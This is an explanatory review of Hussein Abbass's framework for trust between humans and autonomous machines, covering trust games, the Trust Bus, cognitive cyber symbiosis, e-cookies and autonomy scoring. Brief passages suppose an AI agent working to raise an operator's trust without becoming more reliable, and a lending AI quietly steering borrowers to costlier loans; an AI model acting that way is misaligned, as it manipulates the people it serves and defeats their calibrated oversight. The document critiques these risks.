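# Hussein Abbass's framework of trust between humans and autonomous machines

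## What does Abbass mean by trust between a human and a machine?

Trusted autonomy is the study of how people and self-directing machines could hand each other tasks when something is at stake. Huhns and Buell coined the term in 2002 for software agents on the Internet. Hussein Abbass, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra with a background in optimisation, neural networks and swarm intelligence, took up the subject in 2014 and applied it to any pairing of humans and machines. UNSW lists "machine trust" among his areas of expertise, which can mean either people trusting machines or machines trusting people.

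Most earlier research was about people trusting machines. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, wanted to know why operators rely on automation that is failing and switch off automation that works. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The practical aim of such research is calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the machine can do.

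Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016) reverse the question in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data*, asking "How can a machine trust a human?" The machine would have to sense the person, check that it is dealing with the right one, estimate what that person intends, and judge how far to rely on them in that situation. In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) observe that researchers usually work out what trust means between people and then apply whatever fits to machines. This is reasonable if the goal is to get people to accept a machine, but the three argue that an account of how machines evaluate trust has to start from the nature of machines.

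### From a contract to trusted autonomy

In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (2015), Abbass, Petraki and colleagues describe trust as a social contract between two agents. The truster delegates a task and takes on the risk that the trustee will prove untrustworthy. By accepting the task, the trustee promises, explicitly or implicitly, to be trustworthy.

Abbass and colleagues also define trust as a behavioural attribute that depends on how willing one agent is to take risks with another, as a judgement that the truster forms from its own cognitive make-up and life experience, and as a "social operator" that balances the complexity of a social system. These definitions differ in substance from the contract and from each other. For example, a contract needs two parties, but one party can form a judgement about the other without handing over any task. Abbass and colleagues treat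 all four as dimensions of trust and do not rank them, but the contract is the most important to their framework because their definition of responsible autonomy and their formal definition of trusted autonomy both depend on delegation.

Abbass and colleagues define autonomy as the freedom to decide by one's own internal laws and values, within the limits of the environment and sometimes in spite of them. They distinguish it from automation, which is a machine's technical ability to perform functions. A highly automated machine can still be unable to decide what it does. They also argue that freedom only makes sense inside a social system whose members are trying to improve the performance of the whole, so they reject Huhns and Buell's view that every interaction with another agent constrains autonomy.

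Responsible autonomy arises when an agent consciously delegates a task to another agent, or to itself, knowing that the trustee, the agent who takes the task, can do it and is free to refuse. The right to refuse makes this a two-sided contract, in which the delegator must make sure that the trustee can do the job and the trustee must be open about its own abilities. A lift doesn't qualify, because it goes to whichever floor someone presses, but a delivery robot that could report a weak battery and decline the trip would come closer.

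Trusted autonomy results when an autonomous agent deliberately makes itself vulnerable to harm by handing a task to another autonomous agent, or by taking the task on itself. The autonomy required is modest. The delegator only has to be able to delegate, and the trustee only has to be able to evaluate a task, accept it and communicate that it can do it.

Two older definitions help show what is unusual about Abbass's account of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. They were writing about people in organisations, and they restrict the definition to a trustee "who is perceived to act and react with volition". In their model, trustworthiness depends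 on ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts). Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and they say explicitly that the agent can be automation.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness and Lee and See define it as an attitude, while Abbass also includes the act of delegating. Lee and See argue against including the act, because an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off when there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. If trust includes delegation, an experimenter who counts delegations cannot tell trust apart from workload or self-confidence, which makes trust harder to measure. However, including delegation lets Abbass describe an exchange with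 obligations on both sides, which he could not do if trust were only an attitude held by one party.

### The trust game

Abbass and colleagues also express the contract as a game for two players. In their first version, each player gained G, between 0 and 1, when the trustee honoured the trust. If the trustee defected, the trustee won 1 and the truster lost 1. The truster's temptation to trust (G) therefore could not change without changing the trustee's temptation to defect (1 − G). The general version gives every outcome its own payoff. The last column uses G = 2, Z = 1, R = 1 and W = 2.

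| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truster does not delegate | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| The truster delegates and the trustee honours the trust | G | Z | 2, 1 |
| The truster delegates and the trustee defects | −R | W | −1, 2 |

G must be above 0 and W above Z. The truster's temptation is still G, but the trustee's is now W − Z, so the two can vary independently. The game is a social dilemma when G + Z is greater than W, as it is in the example, where G + Z is 3 and W is 2.

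A trustee who cares only about its own payoff defects, because it gets 2 for defecting and 1 for honouring the trust. The truster can foresee this and keeps the task, because it gets 0 for keeping it and −1 if the trustee defects. Both end up with 0, although honoured trust would have given the truster 2 and the trustee 1.

A truster rarely knows whether a trustee is honest, so let p be the chance that it is. Delegating is then worth pG − (1 − p)R on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds R/(G + R). With the numbers above, this threshold is one third. (This is calculated from the paper's payoffs; Abbass and colleagues do not report it.) The calculation assumes a truster who weighs gains and losses evenly. A cautious one would want better odds, which is why their definition of trust by risk propensity is relevant here. W and Z matter only through p, because a trustee with more to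 gain from defecting is less likely to be honest.

Abbass's lecture slides, *On TRUST in Humans and Machines*, give a version of the trust game with dollar payoffs. Without trust, the truster has $10 and the trustee has nothing. If the trustee honours the truster's trust, each has $70. If the trustee betrays it, the truster has nothing and the trustee has $100. Based on expected payoffs, the truster should delegate if the chance of honesty is better than one in seven, a low threshold given the trustee's strong temptation to betray. Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki generalised the game to N players in a separate paper.

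The game also helps separate trust from trustworthiness. A truster may think a trustee extremely trustworthy but hand over only a trivial task. Abbass and colleagues would call the trust in that decision low despite the very high trustworthiness, because so little was at risk.

### Trust or confidence?

An autopilot fits this game badly because it gains nothing from flying well or from crashing. It has no payoffs Z and W, and so no temptation to defect. Abbass and colleagues write that a person who relies on a machine like this, which does not understand trust, has only "confidence" in its performance. For the person to trust it, the machine would need its own concept of trust.

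There is a good case for this view. A contract needs someone to accept it, and a machine that doesn't know what a promise is cannot make one. When a machine fails, people call the manufacturer untrustworthy, because the machine had no choice. Even Lee and See, who speak of trust in automation, concede that automation has no intentions of its own, and that trust between people centres on loyalty and benevolence, which depend on intentions.

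They also describe an experiment in which the difference appeared in people's behaviour. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had participants operate a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Participants were more likely to delegate to the supposed human when they thought they themselves came across as untrustworthy. How they thought they came across made no difference to whether they delegated to the automatic controller.

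But people trust automation anyway, in a sense that researchers can measure. Lee and See cite studies in laboratories and working plants where operators tended to rely on the automation they trusted and reject the automation they did not, although nobody had given those machines a concept of trust. Abbass and colleagues themselves report a finding that is awkward for their account. Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) had people rate words connected with trust and distrust, and found that the participants' idea of trust was the same for human and machine partners.

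The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Mayer and colleagues follow, distinguished trust from confidence by what is in the truster's mind. Someone who never considers an alternative is in a state of confidence, while someone who sees the risk and picks one course over another is trusting. By that test, a pilot who thinks about flying by hand and then engages the autopilot trusts it, however simple its workings. Abbass and colleagues instead based the distinction on the trustee's mind.

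The delegation threshold gives some support to Luhmann's side. A truster compares p with R/(G + R) in the same way whether p is the chance that a colleague is honest or the chance that a valve will open. But the way to raise p differs: with an agent that has interests, one can shrink W − Z, for instance by penalising betrayal, while a valve needs maintenance. This is probably the most useful part of the distinction, and it depends on whether the machine responds to incentives, which is a separate question from whether it understands trust.

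Abbass and colleagues hold that an agent cannot trust without free will. They credit Mayer and colleagues with the same view, although the 1995 definition refers only to the truster's willingness and the trustee's perceived volition. In the 2016 review, Abbass and colleagues use the term in a mild sense, to mean that the truster decides at its own discretion, within the limits of social rules and shared resources, and that no outside party forces the decision. A program could have free will in this sense, but it is hard to see how an engineer would test for free will in the full philosophical sense.

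In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Abbass and colleagues call the distinction between trust and confidence "only a guiding (and not a constitutive) principle", and they accept that other researchers may see what they call confidence in a machine as a different form of trust. The distinction therefore works as a design target for people who want to build machines that can represent trust, but it does not settle whether an operator trusts an autopilot.

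### How a machine would judge a person

Trust often has to run in both directions, so Abbass and colleagues split it into two separate relationships. A person who gives a machine a task is the truster, but the machine is also a truster if it accepts, because it commits time and effort to a task that could be a trick to keep it busy. The machine therefore needs some basis for deciding whether to trust the person.

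In the review, Abbass and colleagues propose seven factors in a fixed order, each depending on the ones before it. The first, reliability, means that the trustee acts consistently and performs steadily. The second, privacy, means that the trustee does not misuse what it learns about the truster. A trustee who keeps secrets but is unreliable is still a high risk. The third, security, covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. It differs from privacy because a thief could break into the trustee's database and take nothing about the truster. The fourth, safety, concerns the conditions in which the trustee works. A pilot who relies on a highly trained air traffic controller with well-protected data links is still at risk if the control room is about to lose power. Abbass and colleagues group these four under "technological imperfection" because no amount of investment can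 bring any of them to 100 per cent.

The sequence ends with complexity, risk and free will, under the heading of "cognitive imperfection". A truster freely chooses to delegate in order to reduce complexity, such as technical difficulty, time pressure or mental load, and accepts the risk that the trustee will defect. These factors describe the truster's position more than the trustee's character, which limits the sequence's use as a checklist. A machine can assess whether an operator is reliable, but to apply the free will factor it would have to assess itself. Abbass and colleagues support the order with argument and examples, but no data.

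For putting a number on a trustee, they survey models from research on software agents. In one Bayesian model an agent counts M kept commitments and N broken ones and sets its trust at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Applied to a human operator who had kept eight commitments out of ten, this gives 9/12, or 0.75; a stranger with no record gets 0.5. Either figure could serve as p in the trust game, and both clear the threshold of one third. (The survey also covers "confidence" in a statistical sense, as a measure of how much evidence stands behind a score. This has nothing to do with confidence in a machine that does not understand trust.)

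Abbass and colleagues consider a single equation too thin for the job. Their alternative is the Trust Bus. A bus, in computer architecture, is a shared channel that carries data between components. The Trust Bus would carry information about other agents to the parts of the machine that form beliefs and choose actions, and it would learn from the messages and modify them on the way. It contains a memory of known actors, a module that produces the trust judgement, and five more modules that support it:

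- Identity management recognises the person and keeps authenticating them for as long as the interaction lasts.
- Intent management estimates what the person is trying to do and explores what could follow from trusting them.
- Emotion management models the person's emotional state. An advanced version would also manage the emotions that the machine displays.
- Complexity management estimates the mental load and the difficulty of the task, for the machine and for the others involved, because an overloaded truster delegates unwisely.
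- Risk management keeps a register of risks, analyses uncertainties and runs what-if scenarios.

Suppose an operator at the end of a long shift orders an autonomous aircraft to change course. The identity module might confirm the operator's identity, the emotion module might detect signs of strain, and the complexity module might find that the operator is handling too many aircraft. The trust module would combine these findings with the operator's record and return an updated level of trust and a measure of confidence in that level.

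The data would come from cameras, microphones and body sensors, including electroencephalography (EEG) systems, which record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EEG system with 256 channels, each sampled 20,000 times a second, produces about five million readings a second. Interpreting the data may be harder than handling its volume. A change in skin temperature could reflect the person's state or a change in the air conditioning, so the machine has to sense the room as well as the person.

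Abbass and colleagues explain what each module in this architecture is for, but they give no rule for weighing a confirmed identity against a doubtful intention, and they report no machine that runs a Trust Bus. They call their larger design, which combines trust with self-management and self-awareness, a "conceptual functional decomposition", and they warn readers not to assume that engineers could develop its blocks independently.

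## How would cognitive cyber symbiosis divide work between people and machines?

The Trust Bus would sit inside a single machine. For whole teams, Abbass and colleagues proposed cognitive cyber symbiosis (CoCyS), which treats people and machines as one network of decision-makers. Their 2015 paper describes the network and the software that would manage its relationships, but only briefly reviews how to divide the work. *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (Abbass, 2019) describes how such software could move tasks between a person and a machine during a mission. Neither paper reports a test of the design.

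### One network, many relationships

CoCyS describes both people and machines as nodes in a network that take in information, process it and act. Each link between two nodes is a relationship, and the same two nodes can share several links. Abbass and colleagues give the example of a mother who manages the business where her child works. The two have a family relationship and a work relationship, each with its own context. The context determines what each of them may do, what the relationship is for and which values apply.

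A machine needs to distinguish between contexts when deciding whose instructions to follow. An engineer might have permission to reset a drone's software in the hangar but not to change its route in flight. A drone that treated all its dealings with the engineer as one relationship could wrongly accept a route change. Abbass and colleagues want machines to detect and represent new contexts themselves, which they list as an unsolved problem.

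Abbass and his colleagues also call for a "natural" medium for interaction between people and machines. People negotiate in a shared language and machines exchange data in a common format, but a person and a machine have no medium natural to both. The touch screen improved on the mouse, but the computer still cannot reply through the user's fingers. Their examples of more natural media are spoken conversation and a robot that conveys confidence through the pressure of its handshake. They suggest judging success by how easy the interaction is but give no scale for measuring it.

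Abbass and colleagues define CoCyS formally as a cloud computing environment whose nodes are humans and machines, and also as a network of computational machines that communicate "smoothly, seamlessly and naturally". They say treating a person as a computational machine is more than a metaphor, but concede that any trust or emotion in the network would be a mechanistic model, which could not match what people understand by those words. This helps clarify their earlier claim that a person can only trust a machine that has its own concept of trust. In practice, having that concept would have to mean running a model of trust.

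### Inside a Cookie

A node in this network is called a Cookie. It manages the relationships between pairs of agents, whether these are two people, two machines or one of each. A machine would run the Cookie's architecture as software, while for a person it would serve as a training protocol. Abbass and colleagues speak of four systems but describe five components, of which only the one for influencing others lacks the label "system":

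- Representation management maintains a model of the Cookie itself and of every other Cookie it deals with. The self-model does not require consciousness.
- Reflection management learns from the Cookie's own behaviour, so that it can predict its future actions and choose better ones.
- Projecting, influencing and shaping others means anticipating what other Cookies will do and finding ways to affect them. Influence acts on another agent's attitude or behaviour, and shaping acts on its environment.
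- Interaction management pushes the Cookie and its partners beyond their usual performance, so that new behaviour can emerge.
- Dynamic calibration checks and corrects the Cookie's models while it runs, which reduces its dependence on a human engineer.

A Cookie would anticipate others through computational red teaming, which means reasoning from the other party's position. For example, before offering to take over a task, it could simulate how the operator would respond to an offer now and to one in ten minutes, then choose the time with the better likely outcome.

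The Cookie would also have to act quickly and explain itself afterwards. Neural networks decide quickly, but their decisions are hard to explain, while logical reasoning is easier to follow but slow. Abbass and colleagues suggest letting a neural network act and extracting rules from it to build a separate store of knowledge for explanations. The explanations would be reliable only to the extent that the rules match the network.

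The influencing component carries its own risk. Abbass and colleagues write that when one party sees another as untrustworthy, an agent must actively work to change that perception. They do not limit this to cases where the perception is wrong. A Cookie could therefore raise an operator's trust without becoming more reliable, whereas calibration means matching trust to reliability.

### From fixed roles to changing ones

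Function allocation means deciding which parts of a mission a person performs and which a machine performs. Driving, for instance, includes watching the road, spotting hazards, choosing a speed and steering. Abbass takes three methods of fixed allocation from Rouse and Rouse (1991). Comparison allocation gives each function to the person or machine that performs it better. Leftover allocation automates everything a machine can do and leaves the rest to the person. Economic allocation automates a function only when the benefits justify the cost.

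The three methods can assign the same task differently. Suppose a car can steer, but less accurately than its driver. Comparison allocation leaves steering to the driver, while leftover allocation gives it to the car. Economic allocation gives it to the car only if the steering system saves more than it costs.

Abbass objects that all three assume a person or machine stays equally suited to a function throughout the mission. An overloaded operator may perform poorly at a function they normally handle well. The methods also treat people like machines, which can leave people with dull work, and they let the designer decide everything without the operator. Dull work can be dangerous because human performance degrades rapidly when a machine does a whole task and the operator only watches for failures, according to studies that Abbass and colleagues summarise. Designers of adaptive automation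 responded by occasionally giving operators small manual tasks.

The best-known form of comparison allocation is the Fitts list of 1951, a set of 11 statements about whether humans or machines perform particular functions better. De Winter and Dodou (2014) defend the list, arguing that it qualifies as a scientific theory by standards such as plausibility, simplicity and generalisability. Abbass's objections count against using the list once and then fixing the roles. The comparison is still useful, because an adaptive system has to compare how well humans and machines would do a job each time conditions change.

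The automation allocation logic is the rule that triggers a change in roles. Abbass describes three kinds, which he takes from Rouse (1994). The examples here are illustrative.

| Logic | What triggers the change | Example in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A specified event occurs | An engine warning appears, and the autopilot hands control to the pilot |
| Measurement | A continuous measurement, such as workload, calls for a change | The pilot's measured workload passes a limit, and the machine takes over navigation |
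| Modelling | A model of the person predicts a future problem | The model predicts overload during landing, and the machine takes over navigation beforehand |

A critical-event rule is easy to state but doesn't account for how the person is coping. A measurement-based rule does, but it may react only after the workload has risen. A model can act ahead of time, but its prediction can be wrong. Abbass and colleagues report Parasuraman and colleagues' view that a robust system needs a mixture of these approaches.

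Augmented cognition, the step before CoCyS, uses EEG readings to guide changes in the division of work. EEG gives signs of an operator's workload and attention without interrupting them with questions. The United States Department of Defense funded early work on brain-computer interfaces in the 1970s, and augmented cognition grew out of another of its programmes in the early 2000s. Abbass criticises this research for allocating work by simple rules fixed in advance. Fixed rules are a particular problem with EEG because readings vary between people and, in the same person, at different times of day.

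### What the e-cookie adds

Abbass replaces the fixed rule with an e-cookie, a software agent that only manages the relationship between a person and another machine. When someone plays chess with advice from an AI, the e-cookie presents the advice at a pace and in a form the player can use and assesses whether the player is trustworthy, but it doesn't play chess itself. Abbass thinks developers could add such an agent to the front of any existing system.

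The e-cookie would infer a person's workload, attention and emotion from data such as EEG, heart rate, eye movements and voice. It would also use data from the machine on the state of the task to predict what comes next. It would then learn when and how to change the division of work between them.

It would also reallocate work according to trust. If someone hacks the machine or feeds it false signals, the e-cookie moves some of its functions to the human. If the human's identity changes suspiciously, the e-cookie moves some of the human's functions to the machine. Suppose an operator flies a survey aircraft while the machine plans the route. The e-cookie might give route planning to the operator if the satellite signals were false, or flying to the machine if a stranger took the controls. Comparing skill alone would not reveal the second problem, because the stranger may be an excellent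 pilot.

This division of work requires a way to detect tampering. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016) define a self-aware system as one that represents all its components in software, measures their states continuously and can detect when someone has spoofed one. Their definition does not specify how reliable that detection must be.

Reliability matters because a false alarm would take work away from a legitimate operator. If the software checked the operator's identity once a minute and wrongly raised an alarm once in 10,000 checks, the operator would lose functions by mistake in about one of every 21 eight-hour shifts (480 checks each). Abbass doesn't set a threshold for suspicion or say what should happen when both the person and the machine are suspect.

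Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, address a related choice, between skill and trust. They suggest that if teammates have little trust in the agent best suited to a function, it may be better to use the next most suitable one, provided that it is also likely to stay within moral and legal limits. They base trust on capability, predictability and integrity, and explore the idea in a simulated maze. They make the trade-off more explicit than Abbass does, but a team would still have to decide how much skill to give up for a given gain in trust.

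### Who may authorise a change?

Abbass uses the term "allocation agent" for the human or machine that decides or recommends a reallocation. An e-cookie is one example. The allocation agent may have authority to make the change itself or may need someone else's approval.

Authority can also come in degrees. On Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Abbass reproduces, a computer at level 5 acts only if a human approves. At level 6 it notifies the human before acting, in time for the human to stop it, and at level 7 it acts and reports afterwards. An e-cookie could have level 7 authority over minor tasks and level 5 over aircraft control.

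Inagaki (2003) argued that a machine may act for safety without an explicit order, provided its operators clearly understand when it will act and what it will do. Abbass extends this from safety to risk in general and names three factors that should determine who has authority: how urgent the decision is, whether the human or the machine has the skill to judge it, and how severe the consequences could be.

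A decision becomes time-critical as the time available shrinks towards the time needed to make it. Abbass gives the example of an aircraft on autopilot with a weather cell five minutes ahead. The allocation agent classifies the situation as too complex for the autopilot and hands control to the pilot, who has time to get over the surprise, understand the situation and prepare. With five seconds' warning, the pilot could not do this.

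The five-second case is difficult because the allocation agent has already judged the autopilot unsuitable. Abbass says that when a human has too little time, either the machine must decide or someone must evaluate the consequences of doing nothing. Letting the autopilot decide doesn't make it competent, so he wants designers to check in advance that either the human or the machine will have the skill to judge a change. In this example, designers might also need to make the system detect bad weather earlier or give the autopilot a safe fallback.

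Urgency can also conflict with trust. If someone hacks a self-driving car just before an obstacle appears, the trust rule would give functions to the human, but Abbass warns that handing over to a human when an obstacle suddenly appears could be fatal. He does not say which rule should take priority.

He also allows a skilled machine to authorise a change when there is plenty of time but the human is overloaded. The e-cookie would have conflicting roles if it both measured the overload and authorised the change, because a mistaken reading would give it more authority. A second check would reduce this risk but create more work for somebody.

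Authority to act is separate from responsibility for the result. A pilot, for example, could be held responsible for a handover that an e-cookie authorised. Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose that designers identify both the decision points, where an agent has a choice of actions, and who is responsible for the consequences. Abbass's three factors deal mainly with the decision points.

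### Distraction and the problem of trusting the e-cookie

Changing roles during a mission can itself cause errors. Abbass acknowledges that these changes can distract people and disturb their situational awareness (their grasp of what is happening around them). Collecting data can also interfere with their work. He presents augmented cognition and CoCyS as attempts to overcome these limitations.

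Passive sensors could help collect workload data without making the operator stop to rate their own workload. But a pilot who suddenly receives a task still has to find out what the machine has done and what remains. An e-cookie might learn to choose better moments to hand over tasks and to present that information well, but only trials with operators could show whether it does.

Learning also makes the e-cookie less predictable. Pilots can memorise a fixed rule for when the autopilot will hand over control, but they may not know what an e-cookie has learned since last week. Inagaki's condition that operators clearly understand when the machine will act is therefore easier to meet with the fixed logic that Abbass criticises in augmented cognition.

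People must also trust the e-cookie, which is itself an AI. Abbass accepts that an unskilled allocation agent could make people distrust the system it manages, and that AIs inside other AIs could make the cause of distrust hard to trace. He proposes designing the agent carefully and "clearly articulat[ing] the level of delegation" and its authority in different contexts. Such limits would reduce the harm an e-cookie could do, but they wouldn't show that it makes good decisions within them. Abbass leaves open how to assess the safety of an AI that keeps learning new behaviours after it is designed.

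Verification raises a similar problem. A Cookie that keeps changing needs continuous checking, but any software that does the checking needs checking too. Abbass and colleagues accept that machines, like people, will make mistakes, and try to prevent those mistakes from becoming catastrophic. Their example is a car body that crumples in a crash and protects the passengers even if the driving software has failed. They recommend several overlapping layers of protection.

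This is a sensible reply, but it depends on the layers failing independently. If two independent safeguards each miss one fault in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. If both rely on the same false sensor reading, the second adds no protection. An e-cookie that reads a hacked machine's data may repeat the machine's errors, whereas a crumple zone works whatever the software does. Abbass and colleagues do not specify which layers would protect people from a faulty e-cookie.

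### Cyborg swarms and symbiomemesis

In their 2016 review, Abbass, Leu and Merrick extend cognitive cyber symbiosis (CoCyS) to a Trusted Cyborg Swarm. They define a cyborg as a person and one or more machines that make decisions together, as two close friends might solve a problem. They rule out connecting brains to silicon. A swarm is a network of these cyborgs.

Abbass and colleagues give the example of a village destroyed by a tsunami. Each site would have a person working with a group of autonomous machines, and the sites would share information and coordinate the recovery. The researchers expect such a network to work a few orders of magnitude faster than current methods, but they provide no calculation or trial to support this.

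Even when the members of a team trust each other and each behaves sensibly by its own standards, the team can do badly. A robot may, for example, save energy to extend its battery life when the team needs it to finish quickly. Abbass and colleagues conclude that each machine must also know the goals of the whole system. Coordination also gets harder as the system grows, since 10 sites have 45 possible pairs and 100 sites have 4,950. In 2019 Abbass described negotiation between AIs as mostly computationally intractable, though he thought most teamwork problems could have solutions in a suitably limited context. A swarm might therefore need fairly fixed roles for much of its work, even if individual cyborgs divide their tasks flexibly.

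In *A model of symbiomemesis*, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2021) examine how machines could acquire the abilities that such partnerships need. They coin "symbiomemesis" for a stable, trustworthy and effective state that people and machines reach through mental interaction, to distinguish it from symbiosis between species. Their formal computational model requires both machine education and two-way communication.

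Machine education gives an AI a structured curriculum that covers ethics, moral values and trust as well as the skills for its task. Two-way communication lets a person and a machine exchange information in conversation. Together, they could ease some of the e-cookie's difficulties. A machine that had learned when to question an instruction could raise a doubt, and a person could explain an unusual request before losing any functions. But completing a curriculum would not guarantee good judgement in situations it didn't cover, so the machine would still need testing in unfamiliar conditions.

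## When does the 2019 paper call a machine trustworthy?

An e-cookie that moves work according to trust needs a standard for how much trust a machine deserves. In *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, Abbass takes this standard from risk assessment. He observes that many definitions of trust share the idea that trusting someone makes a person vulnerable, so he asks what vulnerability consists of.

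### Capability, opportunity and intent

Abbass's answer is a formula:

vulnerability = f(capability, opportunity, intent)

Suppose a family gives a house-sitter the keys. The keys are the opportunity, and if the sitter also knows how to open the safe, that capability raises the possible loss. But the family loses nothing if the sitter's intent is good. Abbass doesn't specify the function f, so readers can use the formula to identify three things to examine, but not to calculate a number.

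It also leaves out the truster's circumstances. *An ontological analysis of threat and vulnerability* treats intentions, capabilities and opportunities as the parts of a threat, and vulnerability as a separate state. If two banks give the same lending program the same powers, they face the same threat, but the bank with smaller reserves is more vulnerable. The trust game accounted for this through R, the truster's loss when the trustee defects.

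For an AI, capability becomes the level of automation, meaning its skills and competence. Opportunity becomes the level of autonomy, meaning the freedom and authority that people give it. This is narrower than the earlier definition of autonomy as deciding by one's own laws and values, because someone else now grants it. Intent is the designer's intent in a simple machine, but in a machine that learns, it can change with experience. Abbass combines the three into four outcomes:

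| AI's intent | Automation and autonomy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the human's | Any levels | The AI's decisions disappoint people, who suspect its intent and mistrust it |
| Aligned with the human's | Autonomy is higher | People over-rely on an untrustworthy AI, become disappointed and distrust it |
| Aligned with the human's | Automation is higher | The AI is trustworthy but underused, and doesn't justify its cost |
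| Aligned with the human's | The two match | The AI is trustworthy and the system is balanced |

A bank's AI might assess small loans well and mortgages badly. If the bank lets it approve both, its autonomy exceeds its automation. If the AI may only make suggestions about small loans, the bank leaves some of its skill unused. Its autonomy would match its automation if it could approve small loans but had to pass mortgages to a person. But if the bank had designed it to sell as many loans as possible, borrowers would have reason to mistrust it however skilled it was.

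The machine is therefore trustworthy in two of the four cases, when its intent is aligned and it has no more autonomy than its abilities support. Matching its autonomy exactly to its abilities makes it more efficient but not more trustworthy.

The 2019 conditions don't require the machine to understand trust. In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Abbass and colleagues had argued that people can have confidence, but not trust, in a machine that lacks its own concept of trust. Under the 2019 conditions, an ordinary autopilot can be trustworthy if it serves the pilot's purpose and controls only the kinds of flying it can handle. Engineers can work towards that more easily than towards a machine that understands what a promise is. But the 2019 conditions drop the two-sided contract, since the machine no longer has to accept the task or be free to refuse it.

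A single comparison of automation with autonomy can also hide differences between a machine's functions. A car's software might reliably keep the car in its lane but fail to detect pedestrians. Abbass accepts that one function may be trustworthy and another not, and that the untrustworthy one may lead a person to distrust the whole system.

His four outcomes also do not distinguish whether a machine deserves trust from whether people trust it. The two can differ, as they did in experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues that Abbass and colleagues summarise. Participants who were new to an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, and relied on it even when their own judgement was better. After some experience with it, they relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing its performance with theirs eliminated this under-use. Operators without such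 evidence could therefore still distrust a balanced machine.

People can also make the opposite error and trust a machine whose intent is misaligned. A lending AI that steered borrowers towards slightly more expensive loans might never visibly disappoint anyone, so people could go on trusting it.

### Who senses, decides and acts

Abbass traces the risks of working with an AI to who performs four components of a task: making sense of information, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and authorising it. Giving each component to either a human or an AI produces 16 possible arrangements. His table covers seven, of which these three contrast most:

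| Sense-making | Decision-making | Execution ability | Execution authority | Human control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human | Human | Absolute | Limited human cognition leads to errors and information overload |
| AI | AI | AI | Human | Low | If the AI is opaque, the human authorises decisions without understanding the reasons |
| AI | AI | AI | AI | None | Legal responsibility and accountability are unclear |

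Complete human control, at one end of this scale, has its own risks, because people make mistakes and can't take in everything. In the second arrangement, a loan officer might approve every loan without knowing why the AI chose it. Abbass rates human control in this arrangement as low, although the human holds all the formal authority. A clear explanation from the AI would give the officer more real control without changing who does what.

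The table describes kinds of risk but not their likelihood or size, so a designer would need other evidence to choose between arrangements. Abbass also notes that real systems usually divide the work more finely than these arrangements do.

### Scoring a machine's autonomy

Matching autonomy to automation requires some way to measure both. Abbass objects that existing indicators of autonomy mostly track the performance of finished machines, which is too late to guide their design. He proposes starting from a list of the functions that a mission needs. Each function has a weight, W, for how critical it is and how much skill it demands. The simplest score is the weighted share of functions that developers have implemented:

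autonomy = 100 × (sum of W for implemented functions) / (sum of W for all functions needed)

The second formula adjusts each weight for neglect tolerance (NT) and interaction efficiency (IE):

autonomy = 100 × (sum of W × NT × IE for implemented functions) / (the same sum for all functions needed)

Abbass describes neglect tolerance as the drop in a machine's performance when its supervisor neglects it. Interaction efficiency concerns how the machine's performance may improve when a person interacts with it.

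The third formula gives half its score to the ratio in the second and half to pairs of functions that a machine might perform one after the other:

autonomy = 50 × (ratio from the second formula) + 50 × (sum of Wᵢ × Wₖ × NBᵢₖ for implemented pairs) / (the same sum for all pairs)

NB is neglect benevolence, which Abbass defines as the time a system needs to stabilise between two successive instructions.

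Here is an invented example of a delivery robot that cannot yet plan its own route:

| Function | Weight | Implemented? | NT × IE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 4 | Yes | 0.72 |
| Track its position | 3 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Plan a route | 2 | No | Unknown |
| Report its battery level | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |

The first formula gives 8/10, or 80%. For the second, the implemented functions add up to 4 × 0.72 + 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.78. If the designer assumes a value of 0.4 for route planning, the total for all functions is 6.58 and the score is 87.8%. If the designer assumes 1.0, the total is 7.78 and the score is 74.3%.

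This exposes several difficulties that Abbass does not discuss. Nobody can measure how well a missing function performs, so the designer has to guess. Here the choice of guess changes the score by more than 13 percentage points, and the more pessimistic guess makes the robot look more autonomous. Once developers have implemented every function, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the robot scores 100% however badly its functions work.

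Counting implemented functions also measures what a machine can do, which is closer to what Abbass calls automation. He says autonomy requires the authority to act, but none of the formulas has a term for authority. A robot that could do everything but needed permission for every movement would still score 100%. He gives no separate formula for automation, so designers cannot calculate whether a machine's autonomy and automation match.

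The direction of the measures is also a problem. If neglect tolerance is a drop in performance, a larger value should count against the machine, but in the formula it gives a function more weight. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the source Abbass cites, avoids this by measuring neglect tolerance as how long a person can ignore a robot before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum, so a larger value is better.

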